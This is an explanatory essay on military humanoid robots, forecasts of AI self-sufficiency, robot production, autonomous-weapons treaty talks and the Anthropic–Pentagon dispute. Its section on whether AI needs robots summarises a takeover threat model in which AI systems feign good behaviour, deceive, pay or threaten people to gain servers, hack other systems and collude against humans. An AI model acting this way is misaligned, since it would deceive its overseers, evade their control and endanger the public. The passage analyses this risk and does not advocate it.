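In July 2026, Brave1, the Ukrainian government's programme for military technology, opened a grant competition for combat humanoids. *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots* (Amir, 2026) argues that simpler wheeled machines still make more sense because they are cheaper and humanoid technology is still limited. The Ukrainian army says that humanoids are heavy and expensive and often fall over. Tollast thinks that four-legged robots are much more likely than humanoids to reach the front soon.

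In September, Fedorov announced a more ambitious project called the Army of Robots. The president had dismissed him as defence minister in July, and he now runs a fund and a company in defence technology, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. The project's humanoid robots would start with simple jobs such as reloading a machine gun, changing a battery or installing a sensor. The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'* cites a report that he wants a robot to kill a Russian soldier within six months.

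Fedorov also wants robots to take a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). Ukraine says it already did this in April, so he may have something harder in mind, such as a defended trench. Today's ground robots cannot clear a trench or a building the way an infantry team can.

Automating simple maintenance jobs may matter more than automating killing. Wheeled robots can already carry machine guns, but people still have to load the guns and change the batteries. A humanoid robot that did these jobs reliably would reduce the maintenance crews' leverage. The US Army tested humanoids in September 2026 and chose five winners in a competition to develop them for military use, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Selects Five Winners in Humanoid Robot Competition* (2026).

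### Robots against a crowd

Ukraine is fighting an army that has its own drones, mines and jammers. Protesters in a capital would have few of these, and robots sent against them would travel short distances on paved streets, probably with the government in control of the mobile network. The defeat of 28 robots near Lyman is therefore weak evidence of how the same robots would perform against people with few weapons.

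Policing a population also involves work that these robots do badly. Police have to search buildings, make arrests and tell an organiser from a passer-by. A robot that struggles with obstacles could not get past barricades like those in Moscow in 1991, or follow people up stairs. A robot with a machine gun is more useful to a ruler who is prepared to kill people, or to convince them that he will. That threat can work even on trained fighters, as at least two Russian soldiers have surrendered to NC13's robots.

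The operators could still refuse to fire, but a crowd would find it much harder to win them over. The crowds in Beijing and Moscow met the soldiers face to face, while an operator in a distant command centre might see only a black-and-white picture. In the formula for when soldiers refuse, distance would probably lower M, which represents how much the operator minds attacking the crowd. A government could also put its operators in another province or even another country.

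Robot operators may have better ways to disobey quietly. Connections fail so often that an operator who did not want to shoot could blame a lost signal. Some South Korean soldiers resisted in a similar way in 2024 by carrying out their orders half-heartedly. But commanders can watch the same video and record every command the operator sends, so this excuse might not work for long.

A ruler who turned today's ground robots on his own people would still need human crews, and probably infantry or police to enter and hold buildings. But he would need fewer people facing crowds, where soldiers have been most likely to change their minds. Ukraine has strong reasons to replace its soldiers with robots, because it has too few recruits and its enemy kills almost anyone who moves in the open. Yet after nearly five years of full-scale war, it still needs infantry to hold the ground that its robots help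 to win.

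## How soon machines could work and fight without people

Forecasts of when machines will manage without people differ by decades. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). In January, Cotra had proposed a test for self-sufficient AI, which is whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to run the power stations, repair the buildings, mine quartz and turn it into chips, and find new materials when the old ones ran out.

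Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not pass this test within ten years, and might within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Giving their forecasts equal weight puts the chance within ten years at 25% or more, because Cotra's figure is above 50%.

Self-sufficiency and the loss of leverage need not come at the same time. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks how far output in an industry would fall if all the people in it stopped working. Today the answer in every major industry is 100%, since a combine harvester does nothing without a driver. She marks three later points:

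- At adequacy, machines can produce something by themselves, however little.
- At parity, losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people.
- At supremacy, output would rise if the people left.

AI that had only just become self-sufficient would be near the first point, so a ruler could still lose nearly all production if everyone went on strike. But most people could lose their leverage much earlier, if production came to depend on a few workers and the ruler could do without everyone else's work.

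### Hands and brains

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots exist but are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the main obstacle is software, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. Lee gives more weight to the limits of their bodies. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up something fragile with just enough force. Robots can dance, but it is hard to make them grip objects this way.

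Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers do not yet have sensors that can record what a hand feels, so robots lack the data to learn from. One reply is that self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for having poorer vision than humans, and engineers might find similar substitutes for touch in robot hands.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, reported in September that the hands of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, were breaking, that suppliers could not keep up and that the robot's AI could not apply what it had learned to new tasks. A month later, Elon Musk said the first deliveries to customers would be in late 2027, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

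Tesla's Optimus robot has about 10,000 parts, and Tesla's managers say the hand is the hardest to get right (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Tesla also plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that would practise tasks repeatedly to produce training data. Much of the early production may therefore be used to train robots rather than to do useful work.

Robot software could improve quickly. Researchers with the chipmaker NVIDIA have built a system called ENPIRE, which has robots run their own experiments, as AI agents already do on computers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, calls it a crude self-improvement loop. Better software can also make up for simple robot hands. The company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with basic grippers, according to Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI.

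Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people fit machines with bigger knobs. If so, robots could take over much work long before anyone builds a hand as good as a human one.

### How long a robot lasts

A human body can work for decades and heals many of its own injuries. Lee contrasts this with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He thinks this gap will take longer to close than Cotra expects. His main evidence is Starship's delivery robot, a much simpler machine. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where these boxes on wheels were delivering lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee guesses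 that thin profits and the need for repairs and human help slowed their spread.

Self-driving cars followed a similar path. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long the remaining 1% would take. Rodney Brooks writes that getting something to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than getting it to work for the first few dozen customers. A Waymo car once dropped him in the wrong place even though he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

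Humanoid robots are already fairly cheap. *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) lists the Chinese company Unitree's prices, before tax and shipping, as $4,900 for its cheapest model, $13,500 for the G1 and $29,900 for the larger H2. Buyers paid Unitree roughly $25,000 (166,400 yuan) on average for each of the 5,215 humanoids it sold in 2025.

What an employer cares about is the cost of an hour's work. Benjamin Todd, who writes about the pace of AI progress, has estimated that a humanoid costs about $18 an hour to operate and that this might fall below $1. Durability could account for a difference of that size by itself:

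purchase cost per hour = price ÷ hours of work before the robot wears out

A $13,500 robot like the G1 would cost about $80 an hour if it wore out after a week of continuous work (168 hours). If it lasted 15,000 hours, or three years at 5,000 hours a year, it would cost 90 cents an hour. Electricity, repairs and supervision would add to both figures, and today's G1 is not capable enough to replace most workers.

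Humanoids also have to compete with simpler machines. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories bought about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025 and 16,000 humanoids. Lee points out that a robot bolted to a factory floor can often do 90% of a task more cheaply and reliably, as long as a person brings it the box of parts, and therefore expects people and robots to keep working together for a long time, each needing the other.

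### From thousands to millions

Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot production. Estimates for 2025 range from more than 13,000 (Omdia, cited in Fortune, 2026) to more than 18,000 (IDC, 2026). Those for the first half of 2026 are further apart. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists counts of 19,100, 22,000 and over 30,000, while *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that claims more than 40,000. The two highest figures come from Chinese industry bodies, which have an interest in reporting large numbers.

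Counterpoint Research (2026), the source of the 22,000 figure, expected shipments of more than 50,000 humanoid robots for the whole year. Its count had passed 38,000 by the end of September, as Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports. Chinese companies accounted for more than 97% of shipments in the first half of the year, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

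Few of these robots do work that could threaten anyone's job. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or producing training data, and another 19% were for greeting and guiding customers. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots worldwide. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places.

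Even so, repeated doubling could make a small industry very large. From 10,000 robots a year:

10,000 × 2ⁿ = 100,000,000, so n = log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 doublings

| Robots made in the first year | Doublings to reach 100 million a year | Time at one doubling a year | Time at two doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 13.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50,000 (about the 2026 level) | 11.0 | 11.0 years | 5.5 years |
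| 500,000 | 7.6 | 7.6 years | 3.8 years |

Recent growth is near the faster rate. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were almost four times those of a year earlier, which is nearly two doublings. IDC expects growth to slow to about one doubling a year, with production reaching 510,000 in 2030.

Denain and Rivière distrust the faster rate. They estimate that humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but it started from almost nothing, and buyers mostly want robots for research or publicity. That demand could run out before robots become good enough to replace workers. Investors have already become more cautious, with investment in China's humanoid makers falling from 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

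If robots became good enough, factory construction and gearbox supply would limit how quickly they could be made. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes, and the world's entire current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many gearboxes each, which would reduce that number.

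Denain and Rivière think that if demand explodes at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant. At the faster rate in the table, two doublings a year, production would grow from 50,000 in 2026 to 12.8 million in 2030, which would require an enormous surge in demand and few delays.

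These estimates assume that people build and run the factories. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have studied what might happen if AI and robots took over this work, which they call an industrial explosion. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, and physical output rises about tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots do the physical work and build more robots and factories, and the total stock of both doubles about once a year. In the last, microscopic machines copy themselves within days or weeks. Growth in the second stage is no faster than the slower rate in the table, but it could continue after human workers had become too scarce to sustain that rate.

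Lee's estimate for this stage is similar. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. He also agrees that production becomes fairly predictable once it is growing steadily. He and Cotra disagree about whether that growth has started. Cotra thinks the tens of thousands of existing robots may need only better software, while Lee thinks they do not yet count as the prototype.

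### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even physically capable robots would need to know how to do the work. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that aren't in any manual. Many other industries rely on similar knowledge.

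Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, since automating those workers' jobs is profitable. She adds that AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. She expects strong pressure to automate chip production in particular, because AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make.

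Lee doubts that replacing the staff would speed things up much. He presumes that TSMC has automated most of the routine work, and that the remaining staff are there to fix machines when something unusual goes wrong. Such jobs would be among the last to be automated, but the work would also produce valuable training data. These workers' rare knowledge gives them the kind of leverage that Iran's oil workers had. They could lose that leverage while still in their jobs if their employer records how they solve each problem and trains an AI system on the recordings.

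### The last people the machines would need

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She thinks that number could fall to thousands, with millions of robots doing nearly everything and people filling the gaps. Lee finds this implausible because the gaps are spread across the world. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables and be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there gets stuck. He expects automation to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs, and companies to hire people for the rest while they expand production:

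people needed = people needed today × share of the work left to people × growth in output

If 30 million people do the work today, and automation leaves people 1% of it while output grows tenfold, the work would still require 3 million people. Those workers could strike effectively if they could organise, but they would make up less than one in 2,500 of the world's population. The rest of the population would depend on the workers being willing to use their leverage on everyone else's behalf.

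Even those workers might have little leverage. Cotra and Lee both consider a world in which AI does the thinking and people wear cameras and earpieces and do what it tells them. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, although he believes it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would not put up with it. Someone who can repair a power station only by following instructions is easily replaced by anyone else who can follow them, so a ruler would still need workers but would have much less to fear from any one of them.

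### A robot workforce as a potential army

Robots that could do most physical work could probably also do some of the work of soldiers and police. RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological change, argues in *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) that a country with enough robots to run its economy would have a potential force larger than any human army in history. New software could turn a warehouse robot into a guard in an afternoon, with no recruitment or training.

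The same article concedes that a working robot would need weapons, protection against damage and secure communications before it could serve as a soldier, and that a government would have to take it from its owner. The robot would also need software that could cope with people trying to trick or disable it, plus ammunition, charging points and repairs close to the fighting. An army could prepare all this in advance, but weapons and charging stations for a million robots would be hard to hide.

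For now, humanoids would make a very poor army. Only tens of thousands exist, and many are small machines made for shows and laboratories. Four-legged robots would be more suitable. Companies made about 81,000 in 2025, and the cheapest cost around $1,600. They are mainly used for inspection, security and surveillance. The US Marine Corps has tested them with mounted weapons, and several armies have modified Unitree's robots, although the company says it did not authorise this. Ukraine's armed robots are mostly simpler than these and need human crews.

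In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the American policy research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of civilian robots might one day be "one software update or hack away" from obeying an enemy. The paper doesn't cover forces that a state builds for itself, but a government that controlled the updates could do much of what they describe.

Many of their examples involve no guns. Hijacked cars could block roads or abduct their passengers, and drones could follow people whenever they left home. A ruler facing protests could seal off a city centre with self-driving vehicles and track the organisers with delivery drones, and would need to control only the software that runs them. Soldiers or police might still have to clear the square, but they would face a smaller crowd.

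To reduce the risk of hijacking, Vermeer and colleagues would give each robot only the abilities its job requires, because a hacked vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They also suggest allowing software updates only by cable at authorised charging stations, and banning civilian robots that carry weapons. They admit that limiting robots' abilities would make them less useful. If Lee is right that specialised machines will stay cheaper, the market may provide some of this protection anyway, because an economy that runs on bolted-down arms and driverless lorries has fewer machines that could be used as soldiers than one that runs on humanoids.

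They also propose giving every mobile robot an encrypted channel through which authorised people could take control if it malfunctioned or someone hijacked it. Whoever held that authority over all the robots could also turn them on the public, and a government could use them to stage a coup, so the authority would need to be divided, like the command of military robots. Manufacturers are a risk too, particularly for countries that import their robots, at present nearly always from China.

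### Whether AI would need robots at all

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AI could overpower humanity without bodies of its own. He assumes that the AI is no smarter than people but can do anything a person could do from a computer. He also assumes that such systems cooperate against humans, and leaves the question of why to other essays.

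The argument starts from their numbers. Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has just trained one can immediately run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky supposes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ a second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to around 6% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money, rent more computers and make themselves more efficient, which would allow still more copies.

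Because people could respond by switching off the computers, Karnofsky thinks the systems would behave well until they had somewhere safe to run. They might persuade, pay, deceive or threaten people into renting property and servers for them, or appear to be working for a company while using its machines for their own purposes. From such a base they could hack into other systems, develop weapons and win over more people. To the authorities, the base might look like an ordinary business that owned a lot of computers.

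Some people expect other AI systems, working for other companies and governments, to stop this. Karnofsky replies that those systems would be no help if they joined in. That is true, but the outcome then depends almost entirely on whether systems with different makers and instructions would cooperate against people. If many of them remained loyal, humans would have hundreds of millions of capable defenders.

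After the takeover, the AI would also still depend on people to run its power stations and chip factories, perhaps for decades if Lee is right, so killing everyone would destroy the AI too. But Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

An AI that ruled through people would face the same danger of defection as a dictator, and its helpers might have an extra reason to turn against it once they learned what they were working for. But it would not need many helpers. If one person in 10,000 were willing to help for money, out of fear or in the hope of better treatment later, it would have 800,000 helpers worldwide. Cotra worries about this most if the machines need only thousands or hundreds of people, because a few willing or coerced helpers would then be enough.

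A human ruler could also use directed workers and soldiers. An AI system watching through a camera on every soldier's helmet could spot hesitation at once and tell commanders whom to replace. Soldiers could still refuse openly and together, but half-hearted obedience like that of the troops in Seoul would be much riskier for them.

If Karnofsky is right, or if AI can keep control by directing people, a public that waits until it sees robot armies will act too late. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. The public would see little to react to while AI systems waited for such a chance.

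Cotra and Lee suggest some earlier signs to watch. Both would track the number of humanoid robots, their cost and the quality of their hands, and Lee would pay particular attention to how easy they are to repair. He considers humanoids the best indicator because specialised robots would leave a person in nearly every process. Cotra would also track how many people are needed to produce chips, power and AI. A fall in that number would show people losing economic relevance even if the machines replacing them looked nothing like humans. The count would not detect AI systems that were quietly recruiting helpers, which only close monitoring of the systems themselves might catch.

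## Attempts to limit autonomous weapons before they spread

Since 2012, campaigners and diplomats have tried to restrict autonomous weapons before armies use them widely. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. So far, neither effort has led to a binding limit on any government.

### Fourteen years of talks

In November 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Its report, Losing Humanity, warned that a dictator with robots could attack his own people without fearing that his troops would turn on him, which is part of the disempowerment argument. A coalition of groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. In May, Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, asked governments to stop developing such weapons until they had agreed on rules.

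In 2014, governments held their first meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. They agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026.

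Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked that conference for a binding treaty, to be negotiated within a year. The talks broke down on 21 November after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The conference instead told countries to develop, by consensus, an agreement that may not be legally binding.

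States at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have agreed to keep talking and have until 2028 to reach a result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the agreement a "significant achievement". Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed merely to talk for a 14th year. The agreement's wording supports Tegmark, because it asks for consensus and leaves open whether the result will be binding, as the 2023 instructions did.

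### One objection is enough

Any of the CCW's 128 member countries can block a decision. Suppose that each had only a 1% chance of objecting to a treaty, whatever the others did:

chance that nobody objects = 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%

The objections come from a few countries with strong reasons for them. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames the United States.

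The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, and most countries there want rules. Its disarmament committee has voted on the subject three times:

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |

The full Assembly adopted each resolution the following month, but none is binding. They called for a report on countries' views, then for extra consultations in New York, and then for the experts in Geneva to finish their work.

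Supporters of limits could write a treaty without the countries that object. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. Members may also leave when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty.

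### What the military powers want

The United States has long argued that the existing laws of war are enough to govern autonomous weapons. The Defense Department issued its main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Under the directive, the armed forces must design these weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use. But the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

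Russia also says existing law is enough and opposes any binding treaty. China has said it supports a ban, but its 2018 definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban using that definition would barely restrict China.

These governments have military reasons for their positions, since autonomous weapons can keep working when their communications are jammed. A country that kept people in control could lose to one that secretly did not, so it would want proof that its rivals were obeying the treaty.

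Proving that a country is complying with limits on autonomous weapons would be hard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares AI with Soviet missiles under a 1987 treaty, which banned one missile and allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Nobody has a similar test for AI. An inspector might find that a drone waits for human approval before firing, but its owner could change the software the next day.

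Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons, and that AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. They think it may be too early for AI arms control. In the meantime, governments could use confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits.

### A treaty on war would leave out the police

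Even a strict CCW protocol would not prohibit a government from using autonomous weapons against protesters, which is the kind of force that matters most for disempowerment. The convention applies to wars between countries and, for members that have accepted a 2001 amendment, to civil wars. The amendment explicitly excludes riots and other internal disturbances.

Chemical weapons law has a gap of this kind. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it on crowds. Human rights law applies to the police, and UN principles allow them to kill deliberately only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. But a ruler willing to shoot protesters is already willing to break that rule.

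A CCW ban might still help indirectly, because a ruler would have fewer autonomous weapons to turn on a crowd if the army had never bought them. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could cover the police directly. Members of the landmine treaty, for example, promise never to use mines "under any circumstances", which includes peacetime and their own territory. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid both the veto and the gap in coverage, but the countries with the strongest robot forces probably would not join.

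National and local rules can also cover the police. In November 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police kill with remote-controlled robots in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. The supervisors needed the protesters' votes, so the case shows what the public can do while it still has influence.

### Why blinding lasers were easier to ban

Governments have used the CCW to ban a weapon before it spread. In October 1995 they agreed on a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale that year, and the United States was developing several. The Pentagon had resisted a ban but changed its position shortly before the agreement and cancelled a rifle-mounted laser.

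The same consensus rule applied in 1995, when countries agreed to ban blinding laser weapons, so the rule alone cannot explain the failure to agree on autonomous weapons. Armies gave up little by accepting the laser ban because they had many other ways to disable enemy soldiers. They could also keep the lasers that measure distance and guide bombs, even though these can injure eyes. The protocol has survived without inspections, probably because a country would gain so little by cheating.

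Autonomy is much more useful to an army than blinding lasers were. It can help a weapon react faster and operate with fewer soldiers. It is also harder to define, since a weapon can drive itself without choosing its own targets. Governments can ban a weapon early if they expect to lose little by giving it up, but acting early does not help much if they already expect the weapon to win wars.

Time to limit autonomous weapons before they spread is also running short. According to ABC News, activists say that armed drones that can attack on their own have already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely. A ban would have been easier to accept in 2013, when few armies had plans that relied on such weapons.

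### What Anthropic and the Pentagon demanded

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's AI contracts. His memo promised "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism".

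In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two restrictions. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he accepted that full autonomy might prove critical to national defence but said that today's models were too unreliable for it. He added that, without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of professional troops.

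Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable. Its refusal to support autonomous weapons was therefore mostly temporary, and more reliable models would remove one of its two reasons for refusing.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February and said the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

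The next day President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the armed forces. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March his under secretary, Emil Michael, who had just called Anthropic a hostile party in a memo, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

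### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, and that nobody had shown a real reason to fear sabotage. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, and cannot change a model or switch it off once the military has it. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

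The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the case under a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk more broadly. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation because they did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during an active military conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

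Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it denies its user some function, and the majority decided that the motive does not matter. Anthropic shapes what each new version of Claude will do during training, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, which is nearly the opposite of Lin's conclusion. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind.

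Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, only the designation under the 2018 law stands, and appeals over both designations could last for years.

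### The case for leaving it to elected authorities

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He and Trump argued that such decisions belong to the elected president, not to unelected technology executives. Michael also had a practical worry, writing that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage rules, but a commander could hardly wait for a company's permission during an attack.

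An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad, which media reports linked to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but Michael said the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working when the military needed it.

The principle is persuasive whatever one thinks of these two restrictions. Another company might refuse to help defend an ally, or stop supplying the military because its investors disliked a war. Democracies expect generals to obey elected leaders even when they think they know better, so it would be odd to give suppliers more power than generals.

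But a government can apply this principle simply by buying from another company. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes the military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. The Pentagon went well beyond choosing a supplier when it tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor.

"Any lawful use" also gives voters less control than it seems to. Where no law addresses a new technology, the administration decides what is lawful, at least until a court or Congress intervenes. If Congress banned both uses, elected officials would set the limit and suppliers would not need to.

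### Whether a supplier can refuse in a soldier's place

Anthropic refused in advance and in general terms, whereas a soldier who refuses to fire can see the crowd and knows what the order is. The company's restrictions exist only in contracts, and it has no technical means of enforcing them. If the military had used Claude for mass surveillance anyway, Anthropic might never have found out.

The government also needs only one willing supplier. Suppose that five companies could do the work and that each has an 80% chance of refusing:

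chance that at least one agrees = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

An illegal order is less likely to get through if more officials must approve it, but the more suppliers the government has, the more likely it is to find one that will agree. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed to were "safety theater".

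A government may not need a company's cooperation. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run and modify the models without asking permission. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use, but by 2024 researchers linked to China's army had adapted one for military purposes. Many weapons also do not need a leading language model. A drone can recognise a vehicle or a person with a much smaller system, so companies like Anthropic have more control over the use of AI for surveillance and planning than for aiming weapons.

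Refusing can also be very expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that contractors in general face growing uncertainty, though CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court. The measures have the same aim as court-martialing disobedient officers, which is to discourage further refusals.

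Companies may also change their minds without being threatened. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone video. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

The Google case suggests that employees can do more to resist than their companies can, at least while those companies need them. Like soldiers, employees are numerous and can watch what others do. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their companies compete with it. But employees have leverage only if they are hard to replace, and AI is taking over more of their work.

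A supplier's refusal can still delay the military and inform the public. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude from its systems, which suggests that it could not replace the model immediately. The dispute also made public what the Pentagon wanted and what it threatened to do. After calling Anthropic a security risk, officials kept discussing its newer Mythos model with the company, so having the best product gave Anthropic some leverage. However, the public has no say in how the company uses that leverage or when it trades it away.

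A refusal trained into the model would be more like a soldier's, because the model could respond to the actual order and the user could not remove the restriction just by rewriting a contract. But the D.C. Circuit has treated such training as a possible supply chain risk, even when the company's motives are good. Unless the full court or Congress changes that, an AI company could lose its military business for building such refusals into its models.

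## Public alarm about AI in the United States, 2025–2026

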